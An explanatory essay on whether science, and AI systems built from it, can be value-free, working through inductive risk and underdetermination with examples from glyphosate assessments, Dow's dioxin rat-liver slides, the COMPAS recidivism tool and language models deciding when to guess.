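# Values in scientific objectivity and the claim that AI can be neutral

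## What objectivity, value-freedom and neutrality mean

Scientific objectivity is the idea that scientific claims, methods and results should not depend on the interests, prejudices or politics of the people who produce them. Much of science's public authority rests on it. Philosophers have argued for more than a century about whether scientists can meet that standard and whether they should try. The argument now extends to AI systems whose makers call them neutral, unbiased or balanced.

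Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether glyphosate, the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup, is safe. Anyone who answers, human or machine, has to settle several things first.

Scientific bodies can differ over what counts as harm. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classed glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) considers it unlikely to cause cancer. According to FactCheck.org's *Politicians Say Glyphosate Weedkiller Causes Cancer But Evidence Not Clear-Cut* (2026), part of the disagreement comes from the questions the two bodies asked. IARC asks whether a substance can cause cancer at all (hazard), while regulators mostly ask how likely it is to do so at the doses people are exposed to (risk).

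IARC and regulators also choose different studies. IARC uses only publicly available data, while regulators also use unpublished studies that manufacturers submit. Benbrook (2019), in *How did the US EPA and IARC reach diametrically opposed conclusions*, compared the tests for genetic damage that the two agencies relied on. The EPA drew mostly on unpublished company-commissioned studies, 99% of which found no such damage, while IARC drew mostly on peer-reviewed studies, 70% of which found it.

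Deciding how sure to be is harder still. A study that followed more than 54,000 licensed pesticide applicators found no link between glyphosate and any cancer, but a 2019 analysis that pooled several studies found a 41% higher rate of non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer, in the most exposed groups. Whoever decides whether this evidence justifies a warning faces what philosophers call inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one when the evidence is not conclusive.

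The last choice is the order in which the findings are presented. An answer that opens with IARC's verdict leaves a different impression from one that opens with the EPA's, even if the sentences are otherwise the same. The date of the answer matters too. In November 2026, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health released three preliminary analyses linking glyphosate to cancer, according to *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group. In December, PBS News' *Does this weed killer cause cancer?* (2026) still described researchers as divided. The EPA's updated assessment is due early in 2027, according to Neeley's *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study* (2026). Two people could make all of these choices differently without either saying anything false.

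### Objectivity of results and of process

Julian Reiss and Jan Sprenger distinguished two meanings of "objectivity" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Scientific Objectivity* (2014). Results are objective to the extent that they represent the world accurately, and a process is objective to the extent that it does not depend on social and ethical values or an individual scientist's bias.

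A process can fail without the result being wrong. In December 2025 a journal retracted a 2000 review of glyphosate's safety because an employee of Monsanto, then the maker of Roundup, had suggested in an internal email that the paper was ghostwritten. Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, maintains that Monsanto's contribution did not amount to authorship and that the paper disclosed it. If the email was accurate, the process was badly compromised, but only evidence about glyphosate can show whether it is safe.

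Philosophers have proposed many more senses of objectivity than these; one counted thirteen in the literature. Hoyningen-Huene (2023), in *Objectivity, Value-Free Science, and Inductive Risk*, argues that most of the supposed senses are ways of detecting or achieving one thing, the absence of distortions that come from the observer. Missing details are not distortions. A short-sighted birdwatcher may report fewer details of a flock than a sharp-eyed one, but the report is no less objective as long as it adds nothing that wasn't there.

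He also describes a report on a demonstration of 10,000 people, 100 of whom riot. The report hardly mentions anyone but the rioters. Every sentence may be true, but the report is not objective because its selection of facts is lopsided. Checking each sentence would not reveal this fault, so checking a chatbot's facts is not enough to establish that it is objective.

### The value-free ideal

A long tradition holds that scientists achieve objectivity by keeping moral, political and social values out of their judgments about whether evidence supports a claim. The view that they should do so is called the *value-free ideal*. The philosopher Heather Douglas reconstructed the ideal from twentieth-century debates and then rejected it. In her formulation, it demands that judgments at the heart of research be "as free as humanly possible of all social and ethical values".

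Elliott, in *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal*, points out that this ideal is limited in scope. It excludes only some values, and it applies only to the internal part of science, where researchers assess and accept results. It is also a norm, so examples of biased scientists do not refute it.

It allows *epistemic* values, which are qualities that scientists prize as signs of truth or good theory, such as accuracy, consistency and scope. It excludes *non-epistemic* values, which are moral, political, social or commercial, such as public health, equality or profit. Some writers call the two groups cognitive and contextual values. For example, a scientist who trusts the study of pesticide applicators because it recorded exposure before anyone fell ill, so that illness could not distort people's memories, is appealing to accuracy. A scientist who trusts it because a ban would cost farmers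 money is appealing to a non-epistemic value, and so is one who distrusts it because Bayer deserves to lose in court.

Even epistemic values leave room for judgment. The later edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* gives the example of fitting a curve to data. A complicated curve passes closer to the points than a simple one, so the researcher has to decide how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. Most philosophers regard that sort of judgment as harmless. They agree less about which values count as epistemic. Hoyningen-Huene, for instance, holds that simplicity makes research more efficient but is not a sign of truth.

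A judgment is *value-laden* if it depends on at least one non-epistemic value. A value-laden judgment is not necessarily false, partisan or biased. If value-freedom is a means to objectivity, as Hoyningen-Huene argues, then we need to examine each departure from it separately to see whether it distorts anything. Critics and defenders of value-freedom often disagree about this step, because many of them treat any departure as a loss of objectivity by definition.

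One argument for the ideal is that if evidence cannot settle disagreements about values, letting values decide what counts as knowledge seems to give that decision to whoever holds power. The Stanford entry cites Nazi Germany, where officials condemned relativity theory because its inventors were Jewish, and the Soviet Union, where the geneticist Nikolai Vavilov died in prison because his theories did not fit the official ideology. Some recent defenders of the ideal base their case on democracy, arguing that people who disagree about politics need a source of information they can all rely on.

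### Weber's version, and what the dispute leaves out

The German sociologist Max Weber gave one of the best-known early statements of value-freedom. In *The Meaning of Ethical Neutrality in Sociology and Economics* (1917), he asked investigators to keep establishing facts unconditionally separate from evaluating them as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Critics had already objected that choosing a topic involves an evaluation. Weber agreed that it does, but thought the objection missed the point. He also granted that the separation is difficult in practice, but compared it to the moral law, which binds people even though nobody fulfils it perfectly.

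Two of Weber's warnings apply to anyone who promises balance. He rejected the idea that a scholar becomes objective by finding a statesmanlike compromise between opposing evaluations, because science can no more prove the "middle way" right than it can the extremes. He also thought the worst abuse of a lecture platform was to press a political preference on students while appearing only to present the facts. He believed science could offer people making a political choice an account of the ultimate positions open to them and of the facts they must reckon with under each. Hammersley (2017) concedes that social scientists now widely reject Weber's proposal, but argues that they do so mostly because they misunderstand it.

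People disagree about less than the slogan "science is value-free" suggests. Reiss and Sprenger, following Weber, divide research into choosing a problem, gathering evidence, accepting a hypothesis on that evidence, and spreading and applying the results. Almost everyone accepts that values influence which problems scientists study and what society does with the answers. Elliott and Richards, in *An Introduction to Values and Science*, mention the cancer researcher who wants to save lives, and nobody accuses such a researcher of bias for that. Ethical limits on research are equally uncontroversial. A rule against harming experimental subjects may stop a study, but it is not evidence about what the study would have found.

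Elliott and Richards use the example of a nuclear power plant to show where agreement about the role of values in science ends. Engineers can estimate how likely the plant is to malfunction, and the public can then decide whether to accept that risk. The public's decision plainly involves values. But to make the estimate, the engineers must choose whether to include the safety records of all existing plants or only of similar ones, and how far to assume that the future will resemble the past. The value-free ideal implies that non-epistemic values should play no part in those choices. Elliott, who is a critic of the ideal, reports that most specialists now consider it untenable, though he and Richards also list a number of recent attempts to revive it.

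### Impartiality, neutrality and autonomy

Hugh Lacey, a philosopher at Swarthmore College, defends part of the ideal and abandons the rest. He divides the claim that science is value-free into three narrower claims, which he defines roughly as follows.

- *Impartiality*: scientists accept a theory if and only if it displays the epistemic values to a high degree, given the relevant data and the most rigorous standards available.
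- *Neutrality*: whatever viable set of values a person holds, there are theories, accepted impartially, that the person can apply to further those values.
- *Autonomy*: scientists pursue impartiality and neutrality without direction from outside interests.

In an interview in Meckien's *Hugh Lacey's Model to Analyze the Relationship between Values and Scientific Endeavor* (2014), Lacey adds to neutrality the requirement that scientific knowledge as a whole should serve all value outlooks more or less equally. Farming illustrates how demanding this is. In *Values and the Conduct of Science*, Lacey (1999) contrasts two questions about a crop: how farmers can maximise production under conditions that others can copy widely, and how they can grow it so that everyone in the region eats well, local people keep control of their lives and the environment lasts. Biotechnology suits the first question,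 while the second calls for agroecology, which studies farms as whole ecological and social systems.

Both are scientific questions, and the same standards of evidence apply to their answers. But if institutions pay almost entirely for research on maximizing production, the findings may all be impartial while the body of knowledge serves agribusiness far better than small farmers. Lacey thinks much of modern science is in this position. He proposes supporting more kinds of research, chosen according to a wider range of values, while keeping values out of the decision to accept a theory. He is less definite about autonomy because research depends on outside money, which makes some outside influence unavoidable.

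Reiss and Sprenger summarise Lacey's neutrality differently, as the requirement that theories make no value statements about the world. A theory about modified seeds passes that test if it contains no "ought", but whether it is neutral under Lacey's own definition depends on who can use the results. A chatbot's answer about glyphosate might likewise match the evidence in every sentence and still serve a farmer's concerns much better than those of a parent living beside the field. When companies and governments call AI neutral, they use the word in further senses, some about intentions and some about equal treatment.

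### Where people make decisions in a language model

A language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, learns to produce text from large amounts of existing text. Its developers collect that text, largely from web pages, books and computer code, and decide what to discard, such as duplicates, spam and pages that a filter scores as poor. In training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and an algorithm adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve the predictions. The procedure has no rule about pesticides, and because it is automatic, it can suggest mechanical objectivity, the ideal of removing personal judgment by following instruments, rules or numbers. But the model's output still depends on the mix of text collected. If that text contains the EPA's conclusion a thousand times for every appearance of IARC's, the model will tend to reproduce the EPA's.

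After initial training, a model can continue text but is not yet much of an assistant. In post-training, people write example answers, raters mark which of two replies is better, and the company writes rules on matters such as caution and contested topics. Another model often does the rating, following instructions that people wrote. Further training then shifts the model towards replies that score well. The operator, which is the business or public body that puts the model into a product, can add standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question. It can also connect the model to a search engine, which brings in someone else's ranking of the sources. A rule to defer to national regulators might therefore determine the answer about glyphosate, as might an operator's instruction to keep replies to two sentences.

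### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Whether an AI system could be neutral and whether a particular one is neutral are different questions, and no single method answers both.

| Kind of evidence | What it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophical argument | Whether people can judge evidence without non-epistemic values, and whether they should | How often values distort actual research |
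| Historical and experimental studies of scientists | How researchers reach their judgments, and how far they differ when given the same data | Which influences on them were legitimate |
| Official and company texts | What governments and developers promise, and in which sense of "neutral" | How the systems behave |
| Audits of models | How far answers to a set of test questions lean, relative to a stated zero point | Whether that zero point is the right one |
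| Surveys and experiments with users | Which answers people see as slanted, and whether reading them changes opinions | Whether the answers are accurate or fair |
| Tests of designs | Whether a change in training or instructions has the intended effect on answers | Whether the intended effect is desirable |

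## The argument from the cost of being wrong

Philosophers who reject the value-free ideal most often cite the argument from inductive risk. Some mistakes hurt people, so how much evidence to demand seems to depend on how bad a mistake would be. The argument has changed a good deal since the 1940s, and some well-known replies work against one version but not another.

C. West Churchman published an early version in *Statistics, Pragmatics, and Induction* (1948). Most people cite the one that Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave five years later. Rudner thought it too weak to point out that scientists choose their topics and have prejudices, and wanted an argument that would apply even to a perfect scientist:

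1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is "strong enough" depends on how serious, in the ethical sense, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgments as scientists, and not only as citizens or parents.

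Rudner thought we would want to be very sure that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of some toxic ingredient before accepting that hypothesis, and much less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's physicists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in those terms. He wanted scientists to make such judgments openly, because others cannot check a judgment they don't notice.

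### How sure to be

Rudner gave no formula, but one follows from elementary decision theory. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, given the evidence. Let C1 be the cost of accepting the claim if it is false, and C2 the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing.

The claim is false with probability 1 − *p*, so accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C1. Rejecting it has an expected cost of *p* × C2. Accepting is the cheaper option when

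(1 − *p*) × C1 < *p* × C2,

which rearranges to

*p* > C1 / (C1 + C2).

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. Doubling both leaves the threshold where it was.

| C1 : C2 | Accept if *p* is above | A claim for which such a ratio might be reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| 19 : 1 | 19/20 = 0.95 | "This drug contains no lethal dose of the toxic ingredient" |
| 1 : 1 | 1/2 = 0.5 | Any claim where the two mistakes are equally bad |
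| 1 : 4 | 1/5 = 0.2 | "This patient is having a heart attack" |

The ratios here are only illustrations, but the heart attack example comes from Heather Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*. She points out that emergency rooms accept many false alarms in order to miss as few heart attacks as possible, while courts let some guilty people go in order to convict fewer innocent ones.

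The 0.95 in the table is different from the 5% significance level that many scientists use. A 5% level means that if there were no real effect, the test would still give a significant result about one time in twenty. It does not mean that a significant result is 95% likely to be true, since that also depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand. Rudner tied his argument to significance levels and was a little loose about this distinction, but his point still holds. For a given test, a stricter level means fewer false alarms and more missed effects, and somebody has to choose the balance.

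The rule does not settle what counts as a cost. C1 might be measured in poisoned patients or in wasted years of research. Carl Hempel, who introduced the term "inductive risk", thought that when accepting a hypothesis leads to no particular action, scientists should weigh the outcomes by the goals of science, such as reliable and systematic knowledge. If he is right, epistemic values alone set the threshold, which is consistent with the value-free ideal. The argument therefore has to include a reason to count costs outside science.

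### Douglas and the rat livers

Moral responsibility is the reason that Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, gives. Put briefly, her argument runs like this:

1. Scientists have the same moral responsibilities as everyone else.
2. Everyone ought to consider the foreseeable consequences of being wrong. Courts call people who fail to do so reckless or negligent.
3. Some choices made in the course of research would, if mistaken, foreseeably harm people's health or livelihoods.
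4. Weighing such harms requires non-epistemic values.
5. So non-epistemic values have a legitimate role in those choices.

Rudner concluded that scientists do make value judgments, whether or not they notice, while Douglas concludes that they ought to. She also considers every stage of a study, including the choice of method and the recording of data, whereas Rudner considered only the final verdict on a hypothesis. Her claim is more limited, though, because she allows scientists to ignore such values when they have almost no doubt or when a mistake would affect nobody outside the field, as in her example of research on beams of atoms.

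Her main example is a study of dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, that Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They dosed rats for two years, then killed them and mounted liver tissue on slides. Regulators leaned heavily on the results for female rats. Robert Squire reread the slides for the EPA in 1980, and in 1990 a panel of seven pathologists read them again at the request of the paper industry. The animals and the slides were the same each time. These are the numbers of rats with liver tumours, benign or malignant:

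| Daily dose (nanograms per kilogram of body weight) | 1978, Kociba's team | 1980, for the EPA | 1990, for the paper industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

At the middle dose, one reading found three times as many rats with tumours as another. The 1990 panel had a new classification system meant to make things clearer, but its members still disagreed, so they voted, with four votes out of seven counting as a consensus. Maine then relaxed its dioxin regulation because of the lower counts.

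Douglas argues that pathologists judging borderline slides should think about which mistake is worse. Calling every such slide cancerous makes dioxin look more dangerous and may burden industry with needless rules, while calling every one healthy may leave the public exposed. An alternative is to hide from pathologists which rats got which dose, so that any bias in their judgements affects all groups equally. Douglas favours such blinding in general, but says it could not fully work here, because the livers of rats on the two higher doses showed signs of poisoning that any pathologist would recognise.

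The counts show that expert judgment made a large difference to the result, but not that anyone's values did. The 1990 panel was using newer categories, and we cannot tell from a tally of tumours what a pathologist cared about. Douglas's argument doesn't depend on showing that values affected the counts, since her claim is about what pathologists should do when they are unsure after examining the slides.

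The same data also could not show whether dioxin has a safe dose. Some toxicologists assume that a substance like dioxin is harmless below a certain dose, and others assume that the risk shrinks with the dose but never reaches zero. A group of 50 rats is too small to reveal an extra cancer in one animal out of a hundred. Countries that assumed a safe dose set their limits for dioxin in the environment about 100 times higher than countries that did not.

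### Reporting probabilities instead

One way to resist Rudner's argument is to deny its first step, that scientists must accept hypotheses. Perhaps they can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do about it.

*Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) gives the clearest example of the appeal of this. A laboratory tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and finds no live virus. That might be enough evidence to accept that the whole batch is clean if a vet wants to vaccinate pet monkeys, but not if a doctor wants to vaccinate children, and the hypothesis doesn't specify what the vaccine is for. Any single verdict will therefore be wrong for one of them. Applying the strictest standard does not help, because it is too strict for the vet. The laboratory can serve both by reporting a probability. It then supplies *p* in the decision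 rule, and the doctor and the vet each supply their own C1 and C2.

Philosophers often cite Jeffrey as having defended value-freedom in this way. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, list him among the critics who think scientists can evade the problem by reporting probabilities. This describes the proposal fairly but makes him sound more confident than he was. He presented his argument as a *reductio ad absurdum*, which refutes an assumption by showing that it leads to an unacceptable conclusion. Rudner had argued that if scientists accept hypotheses, they must make value judgments. Jeffrey added that if they make value judgments, they cannot accept hypotheses, because no single acceptance suits every use. He was arguing against the assumption that science consists of accepted hypotheses. He did not think the probability view was fully satisfactory either,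 and allowed that its difficulties "may be fatal". It needs a theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, which nobody had satisfactorily worked out, and it looks nothing like ordinary science, where textbooks print Maxwell's equations without a probability attached.

Rudner anticipated the proposal that scientists report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. He wrote that announcing that a hypothesis has a probability of 0.8 is just accepting a different hypothesis, namely that the probability is 0.8. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, though he considered the objection one of the strongest he faced.

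Jeffrey seems right on the narrow point that someone can be 80% confident of rain without having accepted any proposition about their own confidence. But a scientist who advises other people has to write down a number and decide what to base it on. A toxicologist who wanted to report only the probability that dioxin causes cancer at the middle dose would still have to decide whether to use 27 tumours or 9 in the calculation. Douglas gives the example of studies that take causes of death from death certificates, which are unreliable for some rare cancers. Nobody knows the error rate well, so researchers cannot calculate precisely how it affects the result. An estimate of the uncertainty is itself uncertain, and so on without end. Brown, in *For Values in Science*, concedes that these further uncertainties may matter less and less, but argues that whether they are negligible depends on the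 case and what is at stake in it.

### Hedging and formal methods

Gregor Betz's *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) makes a more flexible proposal. Scientists can weaken their claims by adding conditions or giving ranges until nobody could reasonably doubt them. A toxicologist could say that pathologists found tumours in 18% to 54% of the rats on the middle dose, without choosing between the readings.

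Brown objects that hedging makes a claim more certain but less informative. A regulator has to pick a number for the legal limit, and a scientist who gives only a safe, vague statement leaves that hard judgment to someone less able to make it. How much to hedge therefore depends partly on how harmful it would be to be unhelpful. Steele (2012) takes a similar view in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*. She accepts that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument but thinks his conclusion holds for scientists who advise governments.

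Sometimes hedging works. All three readings of the slides found significantly more tumours in rats given the two higher doses than in undosed rats, so a toxicologist can report this increase without siding with any of the pathologists. Hedging works less well for the size of the effect, which a regulator also needs to know.

Brian MacGillivray, who defends value-free risk assessment, relies on formal methods. An analyst can run several models, vary their assumptions, and feed the results into a decision analysis that makes all the values explicit. Hicks and colleagues reply that the analyst still has to decide which models to run, how many, and which data to include, and no formula makes those choices. They add that anyone who makes such a trade-off appeals to a set of values, or at least aligns with one.

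"At least aligns with" includes choices that favour one side unintentionally. An analyst may pick a model because it is standard in the field, and the choice may happen to favour the chemical industry even though the analyst made no judgment about the industry's interests. Values can influence an unforced choice, but the fact that it was unforced does not prove that they did.

MacGillivray also worried that scientists, whom nobody elected, are not entitled to decide which social outcomes are worse. Hicks and colleagues take this seriously but do not think it saves the ideal, because even if such judgments are undemocratic, science may not be able to do without them. Scientists could use values that public bodies have already endorsed, such as an environmental agency's legal duty to protect health. Hicks and colleagues also agree with him that philosophers have relied too often on a crude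 picture in which stricter rules save lives but cost money, since a rule that lowers some people's incomes may also damage their health.

### Believing and acting

Isaac Levi attacked Rudner's fourth step. In *Must the Scientist Make Value Judgements?*, first published in 1960, he kept the idea that scientists accept hypotheses but distinguished accepting a hypothesis as true from acting on it. A chemist might believe that a batch of vaccine is clean and still refuse to inject a child with it. If the aim is only to believe what is true, the relevant mistakes are believing something false and staying ignorant of something true. A scientist can be more or less cautious in balancing these mistakes, but Levi argued that this caution has nothing to do with ethics and that the standards of scientific inference can govern it.

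This is a good answer for a scientist who keeps quiet. But Douglas responds that people treat a scientist's public statements as authoritative and act on them, so publishing a conclusion is an act with consequences, even if believing it is not.

Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, defend the ideal on related grounds. In their view, the argument adds nothing to the familiar observation that scientific knowledge is fallible. A significance test only helps researchers decide whether the data contain a real effect. Researchers accept a theory much later, after different methods have ruled out the alternatives, so acceptance does not depend on a single threshold in the way Rudner and Douglas claim. They also argue that bringing in social values would make matters worse, because scientists can hope to settle disagreements about evidence but have no comparable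 way to settle disagreements about values. This account fits the slow acceptance of a major theory quite well, but it is less helpful to a pathologist who has to label a slide the same day.

### The perfect scientist and the real one

Rudner claimed that even a perfect scientist could not avoid value judgments. Dressel (2022), in *Inductive risk*, tested that claim by imagining an ideal scientist who knows all the available evidence, reasons without bias, and puts the advancement of science first. This scientist follows Bayesian decision theory, in which probabilities are degrees of belief and the best choice has the highest expected value.

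Dressel considers the value of all four outcomes: accepting a truth, accepting an error, missing a truth and avoiding an error. His threshold reduces to the same formula, C1/(C1 + C2), where C1 is the difference in value between avoiding an error and accepting it, and C2 is the difference between accepting a truth and missing it. Each value has a scientific part and a part outside science. A number T sets the balance between them, from only the non-scientific part at T = 0 to only the scientific part at T = 1.

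Nothing prevents the ideal scientist from setting T = 1. Dressel grants that ignoring the consequences for other people may itself be a moral judgment, but says it is only the judgment that value-free science is permissible, which defenders of the ideal already hold. So Rudner's "must" fails. The "ought" is more defensible, because when two options are equally good for science, the ideal scientist has no excuse for choosing at random if one would do more good outside it. If one is better for science, the ideal scientist takes it. Ties are common because the available evidence often supports only a range, say 0.3 to 0.4, which leaves many options too close to call.

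He also found a fault in the rule itself. If C1 is enormous and C2 tiny, the threshold is so close to 1 that no realistic amount of evidence would reach it, and the scientist's values have in effect decided the question. An error might also be more welcome than the truth, as when a placebo helps patients only because they believe in it. Douglas's safeguard is that values may affect how much evidence to demand but may not count as evidence. Dressel argues that this safeguard does not exclude either case.

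Real scientists are in a weaker position than Dressel's. They have deadlines and borderline slides, other people act on what they publish, and they often cannot assign a trustworthy probability to anything. Douglas's argument mostly holds for them when, as she requires, the doubt is real and the harm is foreseeable.

### Choices inside a risk score

People who build machine-learning systems make the same kind of decisions. The philosopher Justin Biddle examines these decisions in *On Predicting Recidivism* (2022), which looks at software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Developers decide how to frame the problem and what should count as reoffending. They choose the training data, design the model, and often balance accuracy against how well the result can be explained. Someone also decides how courts may use the score. Gabbrielle Johnson has argued more broadly that no algorithm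 that learns from data can be value-free.

A cut-off between "low risk" and "high risk" is the simplest form of the decision rule. A court that treats anyone with more than a 20% chance of reoffending as high risk acts as if missing a reoffender were four times as bad as wrongly flagging someone who would not have reoffended.

COMPAS, a commercial tool used in many US courts, scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. *Machine Bias* (2016), an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the following two years. COMPAS had rated 45% of the black defendants who did not reoffend as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of the white defendants who did not. Among defendants who did reoffend, it had rated 48% of white defendants and 28% of black defendants as low risk.

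Northpointe, the developer, replied that a given rating meant much the same thing whatever the defendant's race. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

Both sets of figures are correct. Alexandra Chouldechova, in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), explained how they fit together with an identity that holds for any tool that sorts people into two classes:

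FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- *p* is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend. (Earlier it was the probability of a single claim.)
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of those who do not reoffend whom the tool flags anyway.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of those who do reoffend whom the tool fails to flag.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who do reoffend.

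ProPublica compared false positive and false negative rates, and Northpointe compared PPV. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in two groups, but 50% of the first group reoffends and 30% of the second. The product of the last two factors in the identity is 0.4/0.6 × 0.65, or about 0.433, for both groups. In the first group *p*/(1 − *p*) is 1, so the false positive rate is about 43%. In the second it is 0.3/0.7, so the false positive rate is about 19%.

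Suppose the first group has 600 members, the second has 1,000, and 300 people in each reoffend. In both groups the tool flags 325 people, 195 of them correctly and 130 wrongly. But those 130 are among 300 people who did not reoffend in the first group, and among 700 in the second.

No adjustment can remove the conflict while the base rates differ, unless the tool makes no false accusations. Broward County's base rates were about 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones. A developer could equalise the false positive rates by using a different cut-off for each group, but then the same label would mean different things for different people, or the tool would miss a larger share of reoffenders in one group. Deciding which inequality is worse requires a value judgement about how bad it is to jail someone who would not have reoffended, to release someone who does, and to treat two defendants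 differently when they are equally likely to reoffend.

The identity also limits what we can infer about Northpointe from ProPublica's figures. Any tool whose ratings meant the same in both groups would tend to produce a gap like this one, whatever its makers wanted, so the gap is not evidence that anyone decided black defendants should bear more of the errors. That doesn't make the tool neutral, however. Someone chose new criminal records as the measure of reoffending, and police and prosecutors help determine who acquires one, so the base rates may partly reflect where police look for crime.

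### When a language model should say it doesn't know

A language model that is unsure of a fact can guess or abstain. The same rule applies, where C1 is how bad it is to give a wrong answer and C2 is how bad it is to withhold a right one. A student in a pub quiz should guess on almost anything. Someone asking whether two medicines are safe together would probably rather hear "I don't know" than an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

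Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often they guess. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered anyway, out of those it could not answer correctly. In late 2026 the firm found that this rate differed widely between leading models.

A model's high guessing rate does not show that the company behind it thinks wrong answers matter little. The model may guess often because its confidence threshold for answering is low, or because it is overconfident and so exceeds even a high threshold. The rate also excludes every question the model answered correctly, so a model that gets more questions right is measured on a smaller and probably harder set.

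Training can also produce a habit of guessing that nobody chose. Four researchers, three of them at OpenAI, argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". C1 is then zero, which makes the threshold zero, so a model scores best by always guessing. They proposed telling the model the penalty in advance. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% confident.

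Like Jeffrey's laboratory, whoever sets the penalty doesn't know whether the person asking is the doctor or the vet. A company can let the businesses that use its model set the threshold, or train the model to state its confidence and leave the decision to the user. If it does neither, the model will still guess at some rate, and that rate will suit some users better than others.

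## The argument from the gap between evidence and conclusion

Another argument against the value-free ideal relies on *underdetermination*, meaning that the available evidence fits more than one conclusion. It starts with the question of which claim the evidence supports. The argument from inductive risk is about a later question, how much evidence to demand before accepting a claim.

Suppose a gardener measures a seedling at the end of weeks 1, 2 and 3 and finds that it is 1, 2 and 3 centimetres tall. The obvious guess for week 4 is 4 centimetres. But let *h* be the height, *t* the week and *c* any number at all, and consider the formula

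*h* = *t* + *c*(*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3).

In each week she has measured, one of the brackets is zero, so the last term vanishes and the formula gives the right height whatever *c* is. In week 4 the brackets multiply to 6, so the prediction is 4 + 6*c*.

| Value of *c* | Heights in weeks 1, 2 and 3 | Predicted height in week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1, 2, 3 | 7 |
| −0.5 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 |

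A measurement in week 4 would rule out all but one of these curves, but the gardener could then add a fourth bracket, (*t* − 4), and face the same problem in week 5.

The gardener's three measurements don't rule out the seedling shrinking to 1 centimetre. Any sensible gardener would still rule it out, because of what she already knows about seedlings.

In most sciences the gap is wider, because theories describe things that are not in the data. The philosopher Helen Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), gives the example of particle physics, where detectors record signals but the theory is about particles. Similarly, a survey may record a correlation when the hypothesis is about a cause. Scientists connect the two with background assumptions, and the same data can support different hypotheses under different assumptions.

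### Kuhn's five criteria

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn wrote in 1962 that a choice between rival theories "cannot be resolved by proof". Some critics took him to mean that scientists choose by mob psychology. He answered them in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977) with five criteria that he thought scientists share:

- *Accuracy*: the theory agrees with observations and experiments.
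- *Consistency*: it does not contradict itself, or accepted theories in other fields.
- *Scope*: it explains more than the facts it was designed to explain.
- *Simplicity*: it brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unconnected.
- *Fruitfulness*: it leads to new findings.

Kuhn called these criteria values rather than rules because they influence a choice without determining it. Scientists who accept all five can still disagree, since the criteria are vague and sometimes conflict. Copernicus's sun-centred system was at first no more accurate than Ptolemy's earth-centred one. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, because the accepted explanation of why stones fall put the earth at the centre. Simplicity favoured Copernicus only if it meant using fewer circles to explain the broad pattern of the planets' movements. Calculating a planet's position on a given night took about as much work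 in either system.

A defender of the value-free ideal can accept all of this, since the ideal allows epistemic values and the values on Kuhn's list seem to be epistemic. Longino objects that they may not be purely epistemic.

### Consistency against novelty

Longino collected a rival list from feminist writing about science. It keeps accuracy, renamed empirical adequacy, but adds novelty, a preference for theories that allow many kinds of thing, and a preference for explanations in which causes act on each other. It also favours research that meets human needs and that people can use without rare expertise or expensive equipment.

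She then compares items from the two lists. Kuhn's consistency favours theories that fit what other fields already accept, while novelty favours theories that depart from it. Novelty is more obviously political, because feminists value it as a departure from theories they think have hidden what women do. But consistency is a guide to truth only to the extent that the accepted theories are true. If those theories do hide what women do, insisting on consistency with them keeps it hidden, and the criterion will suit people who are content with things as they are.

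Her example is feminist research on primates, which gave female animals a larger role in accounts of evolution but kept the existing framework of sociobiology. Donna Haraway and Susan Sperling, whom she cites, objected that the research left assumptions about self-interested individuals unchallenged. They also thought other scientists took the work seriously partly because it changed so little of the basic theory.

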